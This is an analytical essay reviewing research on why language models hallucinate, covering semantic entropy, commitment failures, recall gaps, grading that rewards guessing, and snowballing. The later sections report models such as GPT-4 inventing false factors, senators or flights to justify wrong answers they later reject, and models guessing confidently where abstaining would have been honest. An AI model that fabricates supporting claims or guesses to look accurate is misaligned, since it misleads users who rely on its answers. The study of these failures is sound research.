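In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite way, to mean a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change it. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Kim and colleagues would call this error a semantic illusion because the model sometimes answers correctly. They would call it confabulation when a model repeats a common misconception under every wording, but Farquhar and colleagues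 exclude errors that a model makes consistently because of its training data. The two definitions overlap only when the model's answers keep changing and none is right.

Farquhar and colleagues detect arbitrary answers with a measure called semantic entropy. They sample ten answers to a question and group those with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. With p(C) as the probability of a group, the semantic entropy is

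SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

summed over the groups. If all ten answers give 1974 in different words, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If the answers follow the distribution for the Ostrey museum, with four years at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is about 1.28 (using natural logarithms). An ordinary entropy over word sequences would also rise when the model merely varied its phrasing.

They tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one in about 79% of random pairs, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy. But grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. One model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the software treated these as different answers and reported a confabulation. The method also can't catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

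Low semantic entropy therefore shows that a model's answers are consistent, but a model can be consistent without knowing the answer. High entropy doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, since the correct answer may be among those sampled.

### Probability on the right answer

Token probabilities offer a more direct look at what a model might have said. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability a model puts on the correct answer at the moment it starts to answer, which they call the commitment step. They add up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the answer:

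P_mass = Σ P(v | question, text so far), for every v in S

S is the set of those first tokens. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the first tokens of accepted answers a total probability of about 50%, with 24% on "Saint", 12% on "St" and 13% on "C". But greedy decoding picked "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because its probability of 31% was higher than that of any single correct token.

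Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass is at least 0.2. They asked 3,000 short questions to each of nine Qwen and Llama models that had been further trained to follow instructions. Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. The trend held for P_mass thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4.

Most of the cases don't show larger models misfiring "despite knowing the answer," as the paper's subtitle puts it. In about 80% of the cases, the model picked a token that could begin the correct answer but then continued to something else, such as "Adam Levine" when the correct answer was Adam Smith. The model may have given "Adam" a high probability because it was confident in Levine, whether or not it knew the answer was Smith, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the two. In the stricter cases, the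 model gave the correct first tokens at least 20% probability but picked a token outside that set.

| Model | Wrong answers | All commitment failures | Strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

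The strict cases make up 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers. They become more common as the Llama models get larger, but in the Qwen models they level off at 6.0% between 9 and 72 billion parameters.

A model can meet even the strict definition without knowing the answer. The Ostrey model meets it by giving 1974 a probability of 30% and answering "1972," but it has only a spread of guesses. In Qwen3.5 9B, the model Yeom and colleagues examine most closely, the correct answer had a total probability of about 26% in the strict failures, compared with 79% when the model answered correctly. These figures, from their own appendix, undercut their argument for this model that the failures differ from correct answers in how the probability is divided among spellings, rather than in how much the correct answer receives. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's spellings before choosing corrected only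 about 2% of the strict failures in the largest instruction-tuned models.

Instruction tuning seems to make large models commit more firmly to wrong answers, and the evidence for this narrower claim is more convincing. In the strict cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 31% in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 57% in the largest, but only from 27% to 31% in their base versions. This fits the evidence that further training often harms calibration. Instruction tuning doesn't fully explain why commitment failures become more common, since their share also rose from 18% to 40% in the Llama base models.

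These results apply to answers of a few words. For full-sentence answers, the paper gives contradictory figures. When the model answered incorrectly, the correct answer still had an average probability of 77% at the commitment step according to the main text, but near zero according to an appendix.

### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that a model can have a fact and fail to state it. They distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall. They could not inspect the weights of commercial models, so they tested for both through the models' behavior.

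To find out whether a model has stored a fact, they show it a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the fact and have it complete the sentence, or answer a question placed after the passage. For example, the passage might lead up to the name of the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. The model counts as having encoded the fact if more than half of its gradable answers are correct on either task. To count as knowing it, the model has to pass the same threshold on four separate questions without the passage. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask in reverse which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In symbols, with g(q) as the share of correct answers to question q:

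encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one completion task

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions

This standard of knowledge is much stricter than that of Kim and colleagues, who require only one correct answer. The standard for storage is more lenient in one respect, because the passage supplies context that a bare question lacks. Calderon and colleagues screened out facts that seemed guessable from the passage and turned off step-by-step reasoning for this test so that the model could not work out the answer.

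One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, sampling eight answers to each question. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already encoded.

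Recall failed more often for rare facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions. When the same questions came with answer choices, the reversed ones were no harder than the others, so a model can recognize an answer that it fails to produce.

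The storage figures are based on facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. Models might be much less likely to store facts about a museum that appears on one obscure page. Smaller models also store fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters did not encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion.

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions worded closely after Wikipedia with natural rewordings, and found no significant effect of phrasing. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, but Calderon and colleagues compared overall results for the two styles of wording. The average can stay the same while many individual answers change, if rewording helps on some questions and hurts on others. Kim and colleagues looked for those individual changes, and only among questions that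 the model had first got wrong.

### Familiar names

A model may also have an internal signal of whether it can recall anything about a subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only some inputs.

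Researchers asked language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. Some features inside the models were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, a feature for known names responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men," and one for unknown names responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men."

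To test whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while the 2-billion-parameter chat model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly every time. Removing that feature's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had earlier refused to discuss. The changes were large compared with the model's normal activity, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

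The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, before any chat training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training used an existing signal to teach the model to refuse. The unknown-name feature also makes later parts of the network attend less to the name, which interferes with recalling facts about it.

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" circuits override the refusal, sometimes incorrectly. A review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the fact the user wants.

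This could explain some confident errors, because recognizing a name differs from knowing a particular fact about it. A model could recognize the Ostrey Button Museum from a page about its collection without having learned when it opened. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that helps predict whether a specific answer will be wrong, but given a wrong answer and a right one, it ranked the wrong one as more doubtful in only about 73% of pairs. When they asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names.

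### Which senses of "know" hold up

The evidence best supports the claim that a model can have a fact available and still state something else. Rewording a question, adding context or allowing time to reason can bring out correct answers that a model doesn't give when asked directly, in both small models and much larger ones. Here, accessible knowledge means a fact that the model states correctly under at least one equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting, with no hints and no retraining. One correct answer is enough to meet this definition, so it also matters how often the model answers correctly. It is much more reasonable to say that a model knows a date when it gives the correct year in nine out of ten samples than when it does so in one out of eight.

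Giving the right first token a probability of 20% is not enough by itself to count as knowing the answer, and recognizing a name is evidence only that the model may know something about the subject. The evidence also does not show that a model has one fixed belief about each fact that its answers either express or conceal.

A model is snowballing if it makes a false claim while defending an earlier answer and rejects the same claim when asked about it in a fresh session. This doesn't require a fixed belief. Knowledge mismatch is harder to identify because sorting training facts into those the model knows and those it doesn't requires choosing a cutoff. If the model gives the Ostrey date in one sample out of eight, Kim and colleagues' test classifies the date as known, while Calderon and colleagues' test classifies it as unknown.

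## Why models guess when they do not know

A model with no information about when the Ostrey museum opened will often name a year instead of saying it doesn't know. The best-known explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, who published it in September 2025. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the following April. They argue that pretraining leads a model to produce falsehoods even if all its training data is true, and that the tests developers use to judge finished models then reward guessing.

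### Generating and classifying

The argument about pretraining is that a model must generate some errors if it is impossible to tell valid statements from invalid ones. A model that generated only valid text, in the proportions found in its training data, would give high probabilities to valid statements and low ones to errors, so its probabilities could be used to tell them apart.

To make this exact, take a set of plausible texts, each either valid (the set V) or an error (the set E), and suppose that all the training text is valid. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution p, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The quiz-taker marks an item valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number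 of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues call this task Is-It-Valid, and write err_iiv for the share of items marked wrongly. They prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts in T, the set of texts marked valid, and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

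The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. An error marked valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The other mistake is rejecting valid texts. If δ is 0, the model gives the rejected texts the same total probability as the training distribution does. But it gives each rejected text at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones get at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest must go to errors.

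Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the only possible texts are the 365 dates. The model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. No date passes it, so the quiz-taker rejects them all, including the right one. This makes err_iiv 1/2 and δ 0, so the theorem puts the error rate at 1 − 1/364 or more, about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

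Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities would be an easy way to lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues gave the same reason for good calibration in base models.

The theorem applies to anything that makes classification hard. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. In OpenAI's post about their paper, Kalai and colleagues contrast sorting pet photographs into cats and dogs, which software can learn, with sorting them by the animal's birthday, which is impossible with any amount of computing power. Other errors come from a model unsuited to the task. A trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, can't tell whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind," because the pronoun is too far back. If "she" and "he" are equally common, the model must be wrong at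 least half the time.

### Birthdays that appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate by counting how many appear only once in the training text. Suppose the text mentions people's birthdays 100 times in total. It mentions ten celebrities' birthdays eight times each and twenty other people's birthdays once each. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of all mentions that come from birthdays mentioned only once, which here is 20%.

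Alan Turing found that this share estimates how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the mentions are singletons, about 20% of further mentions would be of people the sample doesn't include. A calibrated model makes statements about such people at roughly that rate, and since it has no information about their birthdays, nearly all of those statements are wrong. For questions with N training examples, the theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

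err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With only 100 mentions the third term is far larger than sr, and the theorem guarantees nothing. With ten million mentions, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least about 15%. With a billion, it is at least about 19%.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), describes a calibrated learner that memorizes every birthday it sees, even once, and errs only on people it has never seen. The proof uses singletons, the birthdays mentioned once, to estimate how many such people there are, so the bound doesn't imply that models get the singletons wrong. This learner's error rate is at most about sr, so the bound could hardly be higher for a model that memorizes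 perfectly. Real models don't memorize perfectly, and may get the singletons wrong as well.

The calculation also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say error rates may be higher when it doesn't hold. They could also be lower if users mostly ask about celebrities.

The singleton rate is consistent with the fact that models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, since capitals appear often in training text. Kalai and colleagues also cite an experimental study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted relationship. But books and articles tend to be mentioned many times too, and models are known for inventing references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from how networks represent titles, so the singleton rate gives a minimum error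 rate for some kinds of fact but does not explain other errors.

### Models that can abstain

The theorem holds even for a model that answers everything with "I don't know" and so never hallucinates. Kalai's coauthor Santosh Vempala raises this apparent counterexample in a talk and answers it with the calibration term, δ. Suppose the training text always gives the birthday and the model always abstains. The model then puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the text, so δ is 1. This pushes the theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate below zero, and a model that never hallucinates satisfies it.

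By the theorem, a model that matches its training text but lacks the arbitrary facts in it must make some errors. *Innovation* (2026) similarly interprets an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala to mean that hallucination is unavoidable if the model is calibrated and enough of the facts are missing from its training data. "Calibrated" here describes how often the model generates various texts, not the confidence it reports. A model that abstains whenever its best guess has a 40% chance of being right no longer matches its training text, but it could still report that 40% accurately if asked.

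Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, and the theorem already allows for it. The people who wrote that text abstained when they lacked an answer, which may not be when the model lacks one. (Imitating better-informed people is a source of guessing in its own right.)

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a database of questions and answers, attached to a calculator, that responds "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that a system that never hallucinates can exist, but this one would be of little use to most people. As *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out, the substantive question is how many inputs a system can answer correctly without ever hallucinating.

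Even a well-calibrated model can lose many correct answers by abstaining when its confidence is low, because right and wrong answers often have similar confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that answers 25% of questions wrongly. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5% also discards 52% of its correct answers.

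### Right-or-wrong grading

If finished models can abstain, the theorem about base models doesn't explain why they so often guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever q is above zero. Even random guesses at birthdays would earn about ten points over 3,650 questions.

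The incentive to guess is strongest on multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. On open questions, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some information about the answer. Kalai and colleagues find that guessing has a strictly higher expected score than abstaining in both cases, but they assume that the list of plausible answers is finite and contains a correct one.

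"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know." The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The grader is told to give 3 or 4 points to replies that don't help the user and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a reply that contains made-up facts.

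On 5 September 2025, OpenAI illustrated the effect by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison for the Nature version, first with the questions unchanged and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
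| Nature version, question only | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Nature version, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini would have ranked slightly above GPT-5-mini on a 2025 leaderboard that reported only accuracy, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Repeating the test with GPT-5-mini told to guess is more informative, because it changes the instruction but not the model. GPT-5-mini was then wrong almost as often as o4-mini, and gained about one right answer for every ten additional wrong ones. So the large difference in hallucination between the two models came mostly from how willing they were to answer, and much less from what they knew.

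### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × L

This is zero when q = L/(1 + L). To put the break-even point at a chosen threshold t, the grader sets L = t/(1 − t), and the expected score becomes

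(q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version gives it as 2, a slip that the Nature version corrects.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, for an expected score of 0.2, and one that is 70% sure should abstain, because answering would score −0.2 on average. The Ostrey model, with 40% on its best guess, would expect to lose 1.4 points. With t = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule reduces to ordinary accuracy.

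If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the September 2025 results give gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini a score of −51. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the scores are −56 and −201. Either model would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question, which would have given it a score of 0.

Several Indian entrance exams have used penalties of this kind, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and building it into the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialized hallucination tests. Stating the penalty lets one model do well under different penalties by adjusting when it abstains. Without that information, the model would have to use the same level of caution for all of them, and no single level is best for every penalty.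 Some training methods now use scores that include such penalties as rewards.

An experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tested whether the scoring method affects how useful a simple safeguard appears. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the scoring included a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

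In that case, the safeguard also raised scores when the graders applied the same penalty without telling the model, so stating the rule did not make the difference. Stating it mattered more when there was no penalty, where the safeguard helped slightly instead of hurting. But the researchers had changed the safeguard for that condition, so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The models were also overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they were still answering questions they should have declined to answer.

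### Graders or users

These findings don't establish that leaderboards made the models guess. The experiments show which behavior a scoring rule favors, but they don't compare models trained under different rules. OpenAI acknowledges in its own post that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations." Leaderboards affect models through developers, who choose data, training methods and finished models partly based on leaderboard scores. The link is more direct when training itself rewards only correct final answers, as with the automatic checks used for reasoning models.

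Users may also want guesses. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* describes an essay by Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who argues that AI companies have little commercial reason to adopt the remedy. He says it could raise their costs considerably, and that people used to confident answers might leave if ChatGPT said it didn't know even 30% of the time. Xing's 30% is an illustration and doesn't measure how many users would leave.

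If Xing is right, changing the benchmarks would remove one incentive to guess but leave a commercial one. These incentives are hard to separate because some graders stand in for users. WildBench marks down unhelpful replies because users presumably dislike them, and a labeler who can't check a date may prefer an answer that includes one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a related weakness, since real users rarely say how confident an answer needs to be. A model could learn to abstain correctly when told the penalty for a wrong answer, yet still guess when no penalty is stated.

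### Strong associations

A different explanation applies to models that have the facts they need. Hu, Tong and colleagues argued in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) that a strong association learned in pretraining can override information in the prompt. One of their examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there.

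Hu and colleagues prove that the wrong answer wins if its association is sufficiently more common in the training data than the right one's. But the theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two answers, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive detail. They present this situation as one among several, so the case for their account rests mainly on two sets of questions.

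The first set has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds a fact that rules one out and asks which one is being described. The models had no search tools. Hu and colleagues also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, and in another condition gave them both scientists' profiles. The second set has 500 everyday choices like the car wash, with the deciding constraint in the prompt. The scientist results below come from each model's lower reasoning setting.

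| Model | Scientists, names only | Names only, both facts known | Scientists, profiles supplied | Everyday choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% wrong | 2.0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% | 36.4% |

The second column includes a question only if the model had answered both of the separate questions correctly. Errors were less common there, but not rare. Missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, since the models sometimes chose the wrong scientist even when they could state the relevant facts. More reasoning cut Claude's overall error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%, while Gemini's rose slightly.

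It is less clear that strong associations caused the errors. The errors nearly disappeared when the profiles were in the prompt, so the models could follow the deciding fact once they no longer had to recall who it applied to. Every model also erred less when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity alone caused the errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that the cause is particular associations, such as between a person and an award, but they could not inspect the training data to measure them. The everyday choices are better evidence that a model can disregard what the prompt says, because the constraint was in the prompt. Gemini helped write the scientist questions, which may partly explain its low error rates.

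These errors are compatible with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which covers misclassification from any cause. They fit the singleton rate and the grading argument less well. The models had to choose one of two options, so the tests don't show whether they would have abstained. Penalizing wrong answers would help only if a model were less sure of them than of its right answers. Hu and colleagues checked this on the scientist questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Detectors based on uncertainty ranked the wrong answer as more doubtful than the right one in only 53% to 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) likewise objects to treating hallucination as mainly a problem of calibration, because abstaining can suppress a false answer but does not correct the mistaken picture of the world that produced it.

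## Snowballing: how a wrong answer is followed by false reasons

When researchers asked GPT-4 in 2023 whether 9677 is prime, it said no and gave its factors as 13 and 745. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether 13 is a factor of 9677, and it correctly said no.

The example comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024), which defined the phenomenon and first appeared as a preprint in May 2023. Researchers often attribute hallucination to missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues argued that some false claims have another source: once a model has given a wrong answer, it makes up reasons that fit. They call such a claim a snowballed hallucination if the model rejects it in a new session. Their main measure is

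snowball rate = wrong answers whose supporting claim the model rejects / all wrong answers

A false claim does not count as snowballing if the model repeats it in a new session. For example, GPT-4 wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. When asked again in a new session, it wrote that he had graduated from Dartmouth in 1917. Smith never went there, but GPT-4 gave no sign of recognizing the error.

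### The two conditions

Zhang and colleagues predicted that snowballing would occur on questions that meet two conditions. The first, "initial committal," is that the model states its answer before its reasons, as people often do with yes-or-no questions. In their tests, the first token was "yes" or "no" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's. That token stays in the text, so the explanation after it has to support it to be coherent.

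The second condition is that the question is "inherently sequential," meaning that it takes more successive steps than the model can carry out before producing one token. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out per token. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve, in one token, only problems in a class called TC⁰, which split easily into parts a computer can work on at the same time. Finding out whether a route connects two points in a network is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals L, the class of problems that need very little working memory, and most theorists doubt that the two are equal. The case for prime numbers is weaker because it assumes that testing whether a number is prime is outside L.

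The theorem is about problems that can grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that it applies only above a certain level of difficulty, and they don't show that their questions reach it. Their numbers are all below 20,000, so a model could in principle memorize which ones are prime. They also asked about US senators, which mainly requires searching memory. The theorem is a reason to expect errors on such questions, but it doesn't prove that the models had to make them.

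### Three sets of questions

The study used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Every question within a set has the same correct answer, so justifying a wrong answer requires a specific kind of false claim that is easy to check.

| Set | Example question | Correct answer | False claim by GPT-4 | Check in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Is 10733 a prime number? | Yes | It equals 3 × 3577 | Is 10733 divisible by 3? |
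| Senators | Has a graduate of the University of Pennsylvania ever been a senator for New Hampshire? | No | John P. Hale was one | Was Hale's alma mater the University of Pennsylvania? |
| Flights | Can a traveler get from city F to city I? | No | There is a flight from K to G | Is K to G a valid flight? |

Zhang and colleagues chose the primes at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. For the senator questions, they paired every state with each of twelve well-known colleges and removed any pair that matched a real senator.

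Each flight question lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities named by letters. The cities always form two separate groups of seven, with the starting point in one group and the destination in the other. In the example above, GPT-4 proposed flying from F to H, K, G, B and finally I. Four of these five flights were on the list. GPT-4 invented the flight from K to G, which linked the two groups.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B with greedy decoding. Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-3.5 extracted the factors and senators' names from the replies, while the researchers picked out the faulty flights by hand. They then asked the model that had made each claim the checking questions, in a new session without its earlier answer.

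### Error and recognition rates

In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of questions the model answered wrongly. The second is the percentage of those wrong answers for which the model later rejected its own supporting claim.

| Model | Primes | Senators | Flights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 67.8 / 36.9 | 30.6 / 68.6 | 82.0 / 96.6 | 60.1 / 67.4 |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 74.8 / 92.5 | 87.0 / 74.3 | 88.4 / 94.3 | 83.4 / 87.0 |
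| Llama 2 70B | 49.6 / 86.7 | 53.0 / 97.0 | 97.4 / 97.3 | 66.7 / 93.7 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 94.6 / 99.4 | 74.2 / 77.1 | 97.0 / 95.7 | 88.6 / 90.7 |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 98.8 / 96.8 | 52.6 / 90.1 | 76.2 / 93.4 | 75.9 / 93.4 |

In the study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 recognized an average of 67%, 87% and 94% of their false claims. The rates varied widely between tasks, especially for GPT-3.5, which recognized 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors. GPT-4 made more errors than GPT-3.5 on all three sets in 2023, although it was generally the stronger model.

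OpenAI kept updating its models, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests in March 2024. GPT-3.5 made more errors on every question set. GPT-4 improved on the senator and flight questions but said that nearly every prime number was composite. In most cases, the models recognized their own errors more often than before.

Two of GPT-3.5's figures on the senator questions are unreliable. For 2023, the model rejected 98 of 153 claims, which is 64%, but the printed figure is 68.6%. For 2024, one table lists 371 wrong answers and another lists 471. If 371 is correct, the model rejected 98% of its claims, not 77%.

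GPT-4 occasionally acknowledged its mistake and revised its answer. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) likewise found that models can retract their wrong answers but rarely do.

### Attempts to prevent it

Sampling at a higher temperature made little difference. At temperature 0.9, GPT-4 had an average error rate of 81.7%, compared with 83.4% under greedy choice, and still recognized 85% of its false claims. Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search on Llama 2, which kept ten partial answers going at once and compared their overall probabilities. In principle, this could keep an answer that starts with a less probable but correct token. Errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, but errors on senators rose from 53% to 73%, and the average stayed at 66.7%.

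Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question worked much better for the OpenAI models. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%, and GPT-3.5's from 60.1% to 9.4%. Llama 2's average hardly changed, at 66.9%. Most of the remaining errors were snowballed. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers to 1,500 questions and later rejected its supporting claims in 55 of them. In one reply, GPT-3.5 counted three flights leaving a city instead of two, then invented a third flight to match its count.

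Zhang and colleagues next put three problems into each question, for example by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 60.2% of these questions wrongly on average, and GPT-4 answered 56.9% wrongly. The models again stated answers before working them out.

Part of this increase arises because three problems give three chances to fail. If GPT-4 had failed on each part independently, at the same rate as on single questions, it would have got about 21% of the composite prime questions wrong, 12% of the flight questions and none of the senator questions. It actually got 70%, 40% and 60% wrong. The wording of the senator questions may also have contributed, because asking "which of the following states" had sent a graduate of a given college to the Senate suggests that at least one had. Separately, the printed example of a prime question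 is supposed to contain only primes but includes 2171, which is 13 × 167.

Prompting did not reliably fix the problem, so Zhang and colleagues suggested changes to training. A model could learn to write its reasoning before its answer, or learn from examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and a correct solution. They did not test either idea.

### Could default answers explain the results?

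Because each set has only one correct answer, a model that always gives the same answer can score very badly or very well. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. When asked for only a yes or no, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 59.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 50.5%, which is about chance. GPT-4's June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, even though it was prompted to think step by step.

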